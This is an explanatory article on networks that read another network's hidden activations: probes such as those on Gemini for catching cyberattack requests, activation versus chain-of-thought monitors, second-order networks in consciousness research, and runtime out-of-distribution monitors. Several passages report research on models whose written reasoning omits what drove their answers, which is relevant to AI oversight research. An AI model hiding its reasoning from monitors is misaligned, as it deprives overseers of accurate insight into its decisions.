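# Networks that read the hidden states of other networks and map them to fixed outputs

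## What it means for one network to read another

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. In between, it computes thousands or millions of numbers that its users never see. A second network, the reader, can take these numbers from the first, or primary, network as input and sort them into a few categories, such as "familiar" or "unfamiliar", "confident" or "unsure", and "harmful request" or "harmless". Cognitive scientists have built such pairs as models of awareness, and they call the reader a second-order network. Engineers more often use a probe, which is a small trained classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the probes that Google DeepMind runs on its Gemini language models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

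### Units, layers and activation vectors

A network consists of layers of units, and each unit holds one number at a time. Each unit multiplies the numbers arriving from the layer below by a set of weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function. *DeepBase* (2018) gives the most common function at the time as max(0, x), which turns the unit off by setting a negative sum to zero and leaves a positive sum unchanged. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs on example inputs come close to the desired ones. In *Reading a neural network's mind*, Hardesty (2017) points out that the makers of a trained network can look up every weight but have almost no chance of deducing the algorithm that the weights encode.

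A layer's activation vector, h, is the list of its units' values at one moment. A module is a group of units that are active or inactive together.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every token has its own activation vector at every layer. Those vectors belong to the residual stream, a running total that each layer takes as input and adds to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the vector at a given layer as the token's initial vector plus everything that the components up to that layer have contributed. OLMo 3 32B, an open model studied in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026), has 64 blocks of layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces about 33 million numbers in the residual stream alone.

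### The arrangement

A cut at one hidden layer divides the primary network into two parts. The first is a function f that turns the input x into an activation vector, h = f(x), and the second turns h into the answer. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) calls these parts the representation map and the task map. An output channel carries a copy of h to the reader, which computes g(h), one member of an output set that the designer fixed in advance.

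In the simplest case, g computes a weighted sum for each allowed output, and the reader gives the output with the highest score. With only two outputs, one score and a threshold are enough. The reader has its own weights, and the primary network's weights normally stay frozen while the reader trains. Since the reader receives h and never x, its output is g(f(x)), and it can use only the information about x that f preserves. If two inputs produce exactly the same h, no reader at that layer can distinguish them, however large it is.

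An example with four hidden units shows why it can be useful for one network to read another. One input gives the hidden state h = (0.9, 0, 0.7, 0) and another gives h = (0, 0.8, 0, 0.8), so units 1 and 3 behave as one module and units 2 and 4 as a second. The primary network's output weights are (1, 1, 1, 1), so its output is the sum of the four values, which is 1.6 for both inputs. The reader's weights are (1, 0, 1, 0) for output A and (0, 1, 0, 1) for output B, so its outputs differ between the two inputs.

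| Activation vector h | Primary network's answer | Reader's scores (A, B) | Reader's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0, 0.7, 0) | 1.6 | (1.6, 0) | A |
| (0, 0.8, 0, 0.8) | 1.6 | (0, 1.6) | B |

The answer is 1.6 in both cases, so nobody could distinguish them by the answer alone. Subtracting the second vector from the first gives (0.9, −0.8, 0.7, −0.8). These numbers sum to zero, so the difference doesn't affect the answer, but it does change the reader's scores.

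The reader also discards information. It would give (0.7, 0, 0.9, 0) the same scores as the first vector, although the values of the two units are swapped. The meaning of A, such as "familiar" or "harmful", comes from the designer or from the labelled examples used to train the reader, not from the arithmetic.

### What the designer has to choose

The choice of which layers and tokens to read matters a great deal, and a poor one can make a reader look useless. For Gemini, Kramár and colleagues take the vectors of all the prompt's tokens from one middle layer and combine them into a single score. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) uses only the prompt's last token for trivia questions, but averages over the tokens of the model's reply for safety monitoring. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues tried to predict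 which of four options a reasoning model would finally choose while it was still writing its chain of thought, the step-by-step text that precedes an answer. Linear readers on a single token's vector did little better than chance. Readers that learned which tokens to weight most heavily succeeded, but only when reading from the second half of the layers in DeepSeek-R1 and the last three quarters in GPT-OSS.

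At the other extreme, a designer can read a single unit without any training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked individual units by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These units generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The designer of a reader must also choose what it should recognise and which outputs it can give. The target can be a property of the input (such as whether it requests an attack), of an answer still to come, or of the computation itself (such as whether somebody has tampered with it). A reader with a fixed set of outputs has to choose among them. Boppana and colleagues let a text-based monitor reply "N/A" when the reasoning so far settled nothing. Their reader had only the options A to D, so it always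 ranked one of them highest, even at the start, and could signal doubt only through its probabilities.

Finally, the reader's output can go only to a log, or it can affect what the primary network does next. On Gemini, a score above the threshold can trigger a safeguard in place of the normal reply. Boppana and colleagues stopped the reasoning early once their reader predicted the final answer with high confidence. This cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and 30% on the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to shorten reasoning by up to 55%.

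### Reading the text instead, or asking the model

An alternative to a reader is a monitor that receives only the text of the prompt, the written reasoning and the answer. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) formally compares a text monitor, which receives the prompt and the written reasoning, with an activation monitor, which also receives the internal computation. The best possible activation monitor is therefore at least as good as the best possible text monitor, and its advantage depends on how much the text leaves out.

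In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) collected 10,506 cases in which twelve open-weight reasoning models followed a misleading hint to a wrong answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning contained words related to the hint but the visible answer did not. In another 11.8%, neither did. Young searched for keywords, so the search would miss acknowledgements phrased in other words. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic expects text monitoring to get harder because newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning.

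But a signal in a model's activations may also be available elsewhere. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to predict whether a hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors read the model's internal states from the original run. Others read only the states that the same model produced when it processed an altered copy of the transcript, which was either a paraphrase, the same words repacked into one message, or the same conversation under a new system prompt. The monitors with the original states did best in every setting, but by at most 0.014 AUROC over the strongest alternative. (AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) So most of what those monitors picked up could be regenerated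 by running the model on an altered transcript. The alternatives still relied on the model's activations, so this doesn't show that monitors reading only text would do as well.

One could also ask the primary network about itself, though whether this works seems to depend heavily on the question. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal computations of eight open-weight models and asked them whether anything had changed. The models' reports were at chance (AUROC of about 0.5007). A linear reader was tested on the same activations in two of the models and detected the alteration with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy.

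Rubin and colleagues found that the gap in accuracy between a linear reader and the model it reads narrows with training. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a vector to the activations of one of them, and tested whether the reader and the model could identify the altered sentence. Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the nine-way reader was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, which is chance. In the released base model, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%. But the released model's accuracy fell to 37.7% when the researchers added the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

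Self-report already has a practical use when the question is about the conversation rather than the activations. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Anthropic's Claude assess the safety of each conversation right after it replies. On Claude Fable 5, this flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, at a 1% false positive rate. The text of the conversation contains everything Claude needs for this judgement, whereas Ferrara's models had no such text to use.

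### Three questions to keep apart

When a reader gives the right output, there are three separate questions to answer: is the information present in h, did the reader do some of the work itself, and does the primary network use the information? Saying that the primary network "knew" the answer conflates these questions.

A reader's accuracy doesn't show whether the primary network uses the information being read. In the four-unit example, the information about which module is active is present in h, and the reader recovers it with only two additions. The primary network doesn't use it, since its answer is 1.6 whichever module is active. If the output weights are changed to (1, 0.5, 1, 0.5), the answers become 1.6 and 0.8, so the primary network does use the difference between the modules. But h stays the same, and so do the reader's scores and accuracy.

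Presence is the easiest of the three to establish, but it shows less than it may seem to, because a network that has learned nothing can still carry a recoverable trace. Rubin and colleagues trained their nine-way reader on OLMo 3 before the model had any training, when its weights were still random. The reader found the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, against 11.3% for a reader trained on shuffled labels. A reader's failure also doesn't prove that the information is absent. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) attributes its own unsuccessful readings to the reader or its training, because another reader might have recovered the same information.

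A larger reader contributes more of its own computation to the output. Suppose the property of interest is whether the product of units 1 and 3 exceeds 0.6. For the first vector the product is 0.63, so the right output is "yes". A large enough reader could learn to multiply the two values and answer correctly, even though no unit in the primary network holds their product. Barez and colleagues distinguish a property that the activations encode from one that is merely computable from them, and they recommend simple readers wherever possible. A common check is to train the same reader on arbitrary labels and measure how well it does.

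Testing whether the primary network uses information in its hidden state h requires changing h and observing the effect on the network's answer. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a 2021 study that removed properties from a model's activations and measured how much its performance suffered. How well a probe could extract a property did not correlate with how much the task depended on it.

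Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, tested all three questions on real models. They used 80 yes/no items whose premises contradict common sense, such as a fictional world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. Across eight models, a linear reader recovered the answer supported by the premises in at least 96.9% of cases, so the information was present in the hidden states, but the models' own answers were right in only 35% to 52.5% of cases. The reader beat a copy trained on shuffled labels by 30 to 36 percentage points, which makes it unlikely that it had simply memorised the answers.

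The evidence is mixed on whether a model uses the information that can be read from its hidden state h. In one 7-billion-parameter model, Ding and Zhang deleted the direction in h that carried the answer. This removed 96% of the difference between the model's output probabilities for a question and for its reversed counterpart, so the direction takes part in the computation. But when they shifted h along that direction, the model's stated answers hardly changed. The only change with a large effect was replacing the layer's whole activation vector at the last token with one from a matching common-sense item, which corrected 57% of the 42 answers the model had got wrong.

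## Second-order networks in models of awareness

Cognitive scientists began training one network to read another in response to an argument by Andy Clark and Annette Karmiloff-Smith. In *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993), they argued that what a network learns remains knowledge "in" the network and never becomes knowledge "for" the network. *Consciousness and metarepresentation* (Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali, 2007) illustrates this with a network that Geoffrey Hinton described in 1986. Hinton trained it on facts about an English and an Italian family, such as "Maria is the wife of Roberto". Given the first person and the relationship, it had to produce the second person. Each person had a separate input unit and nothing in the input marked nationality, but after training some hidden units responded to it. The network could use this distinction to complete the facts it was trained on,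 but not for anything else, such as sorting the people into two groups.

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky divides a brain into an A-brain, whose inputs and outputs connect to the outside world, and a B-brain, whose inputs and outputs connect only to the A-brain. The B-brain can detect that the A-brain is repeating itself or is lost in detail, and push it to do something else, without understanding what the A-brain is working on. Minsky offered this as a thought experiment. In the simulations that came later, the second network monitors the first but doesn't act on it.

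### Rebuilding the state of a digit network

Cleeremans and colleagues built two pairs of networks. In the first pair, the primary network recognised the ten digits. It had 20 input units for the shape of the digit, 5 hidden units and 10 output units. After each digit, the program copied the 5 hidden values to the second network, the reader, which had to reproduce the values of all 35 units in the primary network. The reader therefore produced 35 numbers rather than a choice from a fixed set. The researchers tried readers with 5 and with 10 hidden units, and trained five pairs with each size of reader for 1,000 epochs (passes through the ten digits).

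Cleeremans and colleagues measured each network's error as a share of its error before training. The primary network, which named the digit, learned faster at first. After 50 to 100 epochs, the reader, which rebuilt the full state, had the lower relative error. The gap then narrowed, and the primary network eventually moved ahead of the smaller reader again. They conclude that hidden patterns become useful to a reader once they are fairly stable, even while the primary network's error is still about 40% of its starting value.

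The crossing of the two error curves is weaker evidence than it seems that the reader can recover something the primary network can't yet exploit. The curves belong to different tasks, so it isn't clear what it means for one to cross the other. The reader's task is also easy in some respects, because five of the 35 numbers it has to produce are the five it has just received, and with only ten digits it has only ten input-output pairs to learn. Even a primary network with random weights would normally turn ten different digits into ten different hidden vectors, which is all a reader needs to rebuild the input.

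### Betting on the primary network's answer

The second pair has a fixed output set. The primary network received each digit as the seven segments of a digital watch display and had 100 hidden units and 10 outputs. The reader took the 100 hidden values as its input, passed them through 100 hidden units of its own, and had two outputs, a high wager and a low wager. It was trained to output a high wager when the primary network identified the digit correctly and a low wager when it didn't. The reader's learning rate was 0.1 in a "high awareness" condition and 10⁻⁷ in a "low awareness" condition. The results are averages over ten networks and 200 epochs.

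The primary network improved steadily, but in both conditions the wagers got worse until about epoch 40, when they were at chance, and then started to improve.

Simple arithmetic explains the dip. Let p be the share of digits that the primary network identifies correctly. A reader that always bets low is right with probability 1 − p, and one that always bets high with probability p. At the start the primary network is guessing among ten digits, so p is about 0.1 and always betting low is right about 90% of the time. This strategy gets worse as p rises. At p = 0.5, which the primary network reached near epoch 40, neither constant bet beats a coin flip. Cleeremans and colleagues found that the readers mostly bet low early on and high later. They call the turning point the reader's "most doubtful moment" and suggest that the reader then starts learning to separate right answers from wrong ones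 by their hidden patterns.

The trouble is that a reader could produce the same curve while ignoring the hidden state altogether, just by learning how often the primary network is right. To demonstrate that it reads the hidden state, its wagers would have to beat the better of the two constant bets, which is right with probability max(p, 1 − p). Cleeremans and colleagues compare the wagers only with 50%. The two benchmarks coincide at epoch 40, and there the wagers were no better than chance, so at that point the reader had apparently found nothing useful in the hidden state. (AUROC doesn't have this problem, since a constant bet always scores 0.5.)

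### Three simulations of human wagers

Persaud, McLeod and Cowey (2007) measured awareness in three tasks by asking people to bet high or low on each of their own decisions. People who know that they know something should bet high when they are right and low when they are wrong. If participants are right more often than chance but their bets don't follow their accuracy, the knowledge behind their decisions is presumably unconscious. In *Know thyself*, Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010) tried to reproduce the results of all three tasks with pairs of networks.

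The first task involved GY, a patient with blindsight who can locate stimuli in the blind part of his visual field without being aware of them. The primary network is an autoassociator, which learns to reproduce its input, and its most active output unit counts as its answer. In the second-order network, comparator units subtract each output from the matching input, and two wagering units take weighted sums of the differences. Pasquali and colleagues trained 15 pairs of these networks and tested them on the patterns they had learned, then on noisier versions to imitate stimuli below the threshold of awareness. They chose not to simulate blindsight by cutting the connections between the two networks, because a cut would obviously make wagers unrelated to performance.

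In the second task, people memorised strings of letters without being told that the strings followed the rules of an artificial grammar. They then judged whether new strings were grammatical. The simulation had to produce wagers on material that the networks hadn't been trained on, so Pasquali and colleagues first trained both networks on random patterns, letting the primary network learn only half of them. The second network learned to bet high when the primary network's input and output matched and low when they didn't. The researchers then reset the primary network, froze the second one, and trained the primary network on the grammar. A short training period represented implicit knowledge, and a long one represented the explicit condition, in which the human participants had been told the rules.

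The table gives the results for people and networks as percentages. An advantageous wager is a high bet on a right answer or a low bet on a wrong one. The last two columns are calculated from the counts Pasquali and colleagues report.

| Condition | Right answers (people / networks) | Advantageous wagers (people / networks) | Right after a high bet (people / networks) | Right after a low bet (people / networks) |
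|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blindsight, below threshold | 74 / 78.5 | 32 / 48.5 | 67 / 94 | 76 / 72 |
| Blindsight, above threshold | 90 / 80 | 80 / 66 | 97 / 92 | 69 / 66 |
| Grammar, implicit | 80.5 / 72 | 49 / 56 | 85 / 81 | 77 / 65 |
| Grammar, explicit | 73 / 98 | 73 / 65 | 88 / 99 | 51 / 96 |

Pasquali and colleagues call the fit to the human data good. Advantageous wagers become more common in the second condition of each task for both people and networks. The sizes of the increases match less well, and the explicit grammar figures for people are extrapolated from a graph.

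The first row has a bigger problem. GY was right slightly less often after a high bet than after a low one, so his bets carried no useful information. The networks were right 94% of the time after a high bet and 72% after a low one, so their bets did follow their accuracy. By the criterion of the original experiments, their knowledge shouldn't count as unconscious. They scored near 50% on advantageous wagers mainly because they bet low on 69% of the trials. Low bets also explain the last row, where the networks were right on 98% of the strings but bet low on 36% of them. Always betting high would have been advantageous 98% of the time.

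The third task is the Iowa gambling task. Participants repeatedly pick a card from one of four decks with different pay-offs, and bet on whether the card will win before they turn it over. People usually learn to choose the better decks long before they learn to bet well, but the delay is shorter when the experimenters regularly ask them about their strategy. In the simulation, the primary network learns to choose decks from wins and losses. The reader takes the primary network's hidden activations as input and learns to bet high before a win and low before a loss. Pasquali and colleagues gave one set of 15 networks readers with a low learning rate and another set readers with a high one. Good betting lagged behind good choices with the low rate but followed them closely with the high rate. Both patterns resemble the human results, though one would also expect a lag from any reader set to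 learn slowly.

This is the only one of the three simulations whose reader takes hidden activations as input. Pasquali and colleagues consider it the least relevant to awareness. They argue that its reader learns from the same task and feedback as the primary network, so it never comes to represent whether the primary network's knowledge is accurate. In an earlier version of the work, *Metacognitive Networks and Measures of Consciousness*, Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2009) add that people could learn to bet well in this task by trial and error, without awareness. The comparators, by contrast, represent the primary network's error and can be used on new material.

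I think the comparators' advantage has a serious limitation, because it depends on having the correct output. An autoassociator's input is also its correct output, so subtracting its actual output from its input gives the error directly, and the second network doesn't have to work out from the hidden state whether the answer is right. The correct output wasn't available in the gambling task, so Pasquali and colleagues had to connect the second network to the hidden units there.

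### Newer versions of the design

Pasquali and Cleeremans have since worked with Vargas, Kastel and others on MAPS, a metacognitive architecture meant to improve social learning. Their paper appears in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues.

*Tutorial 1*, by Fleming, Dumas and colleagues, provides code for the blindsight design as a programming exercise in a course on neuroscience and AI. It keeps the same comparator between input and output but changes the training target. The second network should bet high whenever the pattern contains a stimulus of at least half strength, whatever the primary network answers, so a correct response to an empty pattern calls for a low bet. The second network therefore learns to detect strong stimuli rather than to judge the primary network's accuracy. It could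 do much of this detection without the primary network, because the comparator also receives the raw input.

*Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (Phua, 2025) describes an agent that moves around a small grid world, sees one of two faint cues and reports which one it was. A module called the self-model reads the agent's recurrent state, its shared memory and its intended action. A separate output estimates the agent's confidence from the self-model alone, and is trained on labels for whether the intended answer is right. When Phua set the self-model's values to zero, accuracy barely changed (from 88.5% to 88.2%, averaged over 20 training runs), but the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers by confidence fell from 0.92 to 0.50. Phua compares this result to blindsight.

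Removing the self-model is essentially the test that Pasquali and colleagues had rejected as uninformative. Without it, the confidence output gave a nearly constant value of about 0.54. This result follows largely from the wiring, since the answer doesn't pass through the self-model and the confidence output has no other input. In a second, somewhat more interesting test, Phua switched off the shared memory and left the self-model intact. Confidence stopped tracking accuracy (AUROC of 0.49), and the agent more often declined to bet rather than becoming confident by default.

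### First-order and second-order accounts of confidence

Researchers built the second network into these simulations, so the simulations don't show whether human confidence requires anything similar. Fleming and Daw address that question in *Self-evaluation of decision-making* with a mathematical model that is not tied to a particular neural network.

Suppose that a stimulus moves right (d = 1) or left (d = −1). A person receives noisy evidence X_act, which is centred on d, and answers "right" if it is positive and "left" otherwise. Confidence is the probability that the answer a matches d. In a first-order account, confidence depends on the same evidence as the answer. If the noise has variance σ² and both directions are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

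P(d = 1 | X_act) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2X_act/σ²)).

The person answers "right" only when X_act is positive, and the probability that "right" is correct is then above 0.5. The same holds for "left" by symmetry. So a first-order system can have low confidence in its answer, but it can never compute that the answer it just gave was probably wrong. People routinely detect their own mistakes, often very quickly.

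One remedy is to let evidence keep arriving after the answer, which Fleming and Daw call a post-decisional model. Their own second-order model instead gives confidence its own evidence, X_conf, which has a correlation ρ with X_act. The system then treats its own answer almost as it would treat someone else's, and asks how likely that answer would be under each state of the world:

P(d | X_conf, a) ∝ P(d | X_conf) × P(a | X_conf, d).

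Suppose ρ is 0.6 and the noise variance is 1 for both kinds of evidence. When X_conf is 0, it favours neither direction, but confidence after the answer "right" is still 0.69, because answers are usually correct and the answer is therefore itself evidence. When X_conf is 1.5, which strongly favours "right", but the answer was "left", confidence in that answer is only about 0.20, which means the system has detected a probable error.

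| Account | Evidence used for confidence | Can it detect errors? | Does the answer itself change confidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | The same as for the answer | No | No |
| Post-decisional | The same, plus later evidence | Yes | No |
| Second-order | Separate but correlated evidence, plus the answer | Yes | Yes |

All three models reproduce the common finding that confidence typically rises with the strength of the stimulus when people are right and falls with it when they are wrong, so this pattern can't be used to tell the models apart. A better test is how giving an answer affects confidence. Fleming and Daw cite an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues (2016), in which people judged whether a word solved an anagram. Confidence separated right from wrong judgements better when people rated it after deciding than when they rated it before, as the second-order model predicts.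 The model also predicts lower confidence overall after a decision, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. In another experiment, Fleming and colleagues used magnetic pulses to stimulate the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements. Pulses that conflicted with a person's action lowered their confidence in correct answers without changing their accuracy.

The evidence is mixed. Maniscalco and Lau (2016) found that a model in which confidence uses a noisy copy of the decision evidence fitted people's ratings better than models with two parallel streams. Fleming and Daw can treat that model as a special case of their framework, with a high ρ and extra noise in X_conf, and they don't claim that confidence always involves a second-order computation. This flexibility makes the framework useful for comparing theories but harder to refute as a whole.

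If ρ is 1 and the two noise levels are equal, the second-order model reduces to the first-order one and cannot detect errors. Similarly, an artificial reader whose only input is the quantity that determines the answer could indicate that the answer is uncertain, but not that it is probably wrong. To detect a probable error, it would need information that the answer doesn't already reflect. A hidden layer may well contain such information, which is one reason to read from it rather than from the output.

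### From reading a state to being conscious of it

The link to consciousness comes from the philosopher David Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory, according to which a mental state, such as seeing a red apple, is conscious only if the person also represents themselves as being in that state. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) calls the theory seemingly "engineer-friendly" because it offers a blueprint for building a conscious machine. Cleeremans and colleagues defend a version they call the radical plasticity thesis, in which a system has conscious experience if and only if it has learned about its own representations of the world. They intend their reader networks as a first, very limited step towards such learning.

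They consider the objection that if a representation isn't conscious merely because it exists, a representation of that representation shouldn't be either. They reply that the second kind informs the agent about its own internal states and lets it develop an understanding of how it works. They also require that the system has learned about its representations by itself, over its development, and that it cares about what happens to it. They held that no artificial system of the time could meet these conditions, and Pasquali and colleagues say that their networks aren't conscious in any sense.

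I don't find the reply fully convincing. It explains how the two kinds of representation differ in content, but the objection was about why any content should bring experience with it. The reply seems to rely heavily on the requirement that the system should care, which the simulations don't model. They don't really model the first condition either, since the researchers supply the correct wagers during training. The wager also doesn't go back to the primary network, so the agent as a whole does nothing with the information. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's complaint then applies to the reader too, because its knowledge about the primary network is only "in" the reader. Pasquali and colleagues assume that higher-order representations can control lower-level processing, as Minsky's B-brain does, but they didn't simulate this.

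*From cacophony to hierarchy* presents a related objection about where the chain of representations ends. The higher-order thought either needs a further thought to make it conscious, which leads to an infinite regress, or is unconscious, in which case it is unclear how it could make anything else conscious. Pasquali and colleagues take the second option, assuming that simple second-order representations are unconscious unless the system builds further ones on top of them. This stops the regress but doesn't explain how an unconscious representation could make something else conscious.

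*Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (2026) objects that modern networks already estimate confidence in their own outputs, and many contain explicit metacognitive components, yet it isn't plausible that they have higher-order experiences. If that's right, reading one's own states can't be sufficient for consciousness. It could still be necessary, and Cleeremans and colleagues could answer that these networks don't meet their two extra conditions.

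Anil Seth argued in 2007 that wagering after a decision measures metacognitive content, not sensory consciousness. His objection applies whichever theory is right. A person who bets well knows something about their own decision but may not have seen anything. Fleming and Daw point to blindsight patients, who may develop a hunch that their response was correct without acknowledging any visual experience. A person can also see a stimulus clearly and still bet low out of caution. Pasquali and colleagues accept that wagering may be open to bias, since it requires a decision about a decision. A high wager means even less in the gambling network, where it indicates only that the hidden state resembles states that came before a win during training.

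## Readers that record which units or modules are active

The second-order networks used in consciousness research learn weights that map a hidden state to a wager. Another kind of reader relies mainly on stored patterns of activity that the primary network produced during training. It compares each new pattern with them and outputs "familiar" or "novel". The "novel" output is useful because an ordinary classifier always assigns the input to one of the classes it was trained on. For example, a network trained on the ten digits will classify a letter as a digit.

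### On/off codes

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a reader of this kind, designed with self-driving cars in mind. In the paper's example, the primary network classifies a scooter as a car, and the reader raises a warning because no car in the training data produced a similar hidden state.

The monitored layer applies max(0, x), so each unit's output is either zero or positive. The reader records each positive output as 1 and each zero as 0, producing a binary code for the layer's state. For example, (0.9, 0, 0.7, 0) becomes 1010. After training, the researchers run the training images through the primary network again and store the codes of those it classifies correctly, with a separate list for each class. In use, the primary network first classifies an image, for example as a stop sign, and the reader then looks for the image's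 code in the list for stop signs.

Exact matching would reject too many ordinary images, so the reader also accepts codes that differ from a stored one in at most γ places (a Hamming distance of at most γ). With γ = 1, the stored code 1010 also covers 0010, 1110, 1000 and 1011. Cheng and colleagues call the enlarged list the network's "comfort zone" for that class.

This zone is hard to store. A layer of 40 units allows 2⁴⁰ codes, or about 1.1 trillion, so a table with one yes/no bit for each code would take up 137 gigabytes per class. Far fewer codes actually occur, at most 60,000 for the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. But each 40-bit code has 40 neighbours at distance 1 and 780 at distance 2, so γ = 2 expands each stored code into 821 codes.

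Cheng and colleagues use a binary decision diagram, which works like a flow chart that tests one bit at a time and merges branches with the same outcome. If a dash stands for either value, the three entries –01, 0–1 and 00– cover the stored code 001 and all its neighbours. A lookup checks each unit at most once, however large γ is. The diagram can still grow too large, and the researchers put the practical limit at around 200 units. For bigger layers, they monitor only the units with the most influence on the class in question. In the last hidden layer, that influence is usually the size of the unit's output weight.

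They tested the reader on a 40-unit layer of a digit-recognition network and on a network that recognizes German traffic signs. In the traffic-sign network, they monitored only stop signs and only a quarter of an 84-unit layer. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

| Images | γ | Share of images flagged | Wrong answers among flagged images | Share of all wrong answers flagged |
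|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |
| Stop signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% | – |
| Stop signs | 1 | 15.00% | 19.44% | – |
| Stop signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% | – |
| Stop signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% | – |

(The last column is blank for stop signs because the only error rate available, 3.27%, is for all 43 kinds of sign.)

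The digit network is wrong on 1.19% of all images but on 31.66% of those the reader flags at γ = 2, about 27 times as often. At that setting, though, the reader misses most errors. It flags 60 of the 10,000 images, and these include only 19 of the digit network's roughly 119 errors. At γ = 0 it catches 82 of the errors but also raises 684 false alarms. These rates come from the validation images used to choose γ, so the rates on fresh images could be somewhat worse.

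At γ = 2, the stored codes from 60,000 training images cover at most 49 million of the 1.1 trillion possible codes, or less than 0.005%. Yet 99.4% of the validation digits fall inside the zone for the class that the network predicts. The hidden states of ordinary digits must therefore be concentrated in a tiny part of the space.

Cheng and colleagues stress that a warning is always genuine, unlike the output of a statistical detector, and they expect this to make safety certification easier. But a warning guarantees only that no correctly classified training image of that class produced a code within γ places of the current one. At γ = 2, about two thirds of the warnings concern digits that the network got right. The absence of a warning doesn't guarantee that the answer is right either. The researchers also suggest tracking how often warnings occur. If the rate rises after deployment, the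 inputs have probably changed and the network may need an update.

### Ranges instead of bits

An on/off code treats an activation of 0.01 the same as one of 10. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) keeps more information about magnitude by storing the lowest and highest values that each unit took for each class. The ranges for each class form a box. If the activation vector lies outside the box for the class that the primary network predicts, the system outputs "do not know" instead of that class.

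Their worked example has a hidden layer with two units. Four training inputs of class A give (0.3, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.4, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48), so the box for A runs from 0.3 to 0.52 for the first unit and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. The five inputs of class B give a box from 0 to 0.04 and from 0.27 to 0.39. A new input that produces (0.2, 0.4) lies outside both boxes, so the reader rejects it whichever class the primary network predicts. An on/off reader would accept it in either case, because its code is 11, which both classes produced in training.

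Boxes can also miss unfamiliar inputs, because they record each unit's range separately. The vector (0.3, 0.51) is inside the box for A, although no training input combined the first unit's lowest value with the second unit's highest. Henzinger and colleagues reduce the empty space in boxes by clustering each class's vectors and drawing a box around each cluster. They also tried "octagons", which limit pairs of units jointly. Octagons took 121 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for boxes, and boxes on four layers detected more unfamiliar inputs with fewer false alarms than octagons on one layer. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) compared boxes with further shapes and kept the boxes, largely because they take little memory to store and little computation to check.

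To test the reader on unfamiliar inputs, Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on only some of the classes in a dataset and then tested them on all of the classes. The datasets contained digits, pictures of clothing, small colour photographs and traffic signs. They also tried the simpler method of rejecting any answer to which the primary network gave a low probability, with cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.99. This worked poorly when the network had been trained on only a few classes, because the network often gave one of them a probability close to 1 even when the input belonged to none of them. Training doesn't make a network lower its confidence on unfamiliar inputs, which is a good reason to look at the hidden layers.

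When the researchers also used the test images of the known classes to build the boxes, false alarms disappeared and the detection of unfamiliar classes often barely changed. False alarms had to disappear, because a box contains every vector used to build it and the researchers tested on the same images. The detection result is more informative, because it shows that the boxes could grow to cover those extra images without taking in many of the unfamiliar ones. In a more practical test with five known and five unknown digits, widening the boxes by 9% was enough to remove all false alarms.

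Checking was also faster with the boxes, taking about 2 seconds for 10,000 digits on four layers, compared with 17 seconds for the on/off reader on one layer. Creating the boxes took 8 seconds, compared with 48 for the decision diagram, but clustering the vectors took another 159 seconds. On an 84-unit layer, the decision diagram exceeded the machine's 8 gigabytes of memory, so the limit of about 200 units seems too high for some data.

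*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) uses two bits per unit to record which of four intervals contains the unit's value. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), an overview of the field, notes that the Hamming distance between such codes loses its physical meaning. If the intervals are numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11, the neighbours 01 and 10 differ in two bits, while 00 and 10, which are further apart, differ in only one.

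The overview also describes on/off readers that count the differing bits between two codes instead of using decision diagrams. This largely removes the storage problem, because the reader can keep the original codes and apply the tolerance only when a new one arrives. Sixty thousand codes of 40 bits fit into 300 kilobytes. However, the reader may have to compare each new code with every stored one. According to the overview, a recent detector of this type outperformed other techniques for recognising unfamiliar inputs.

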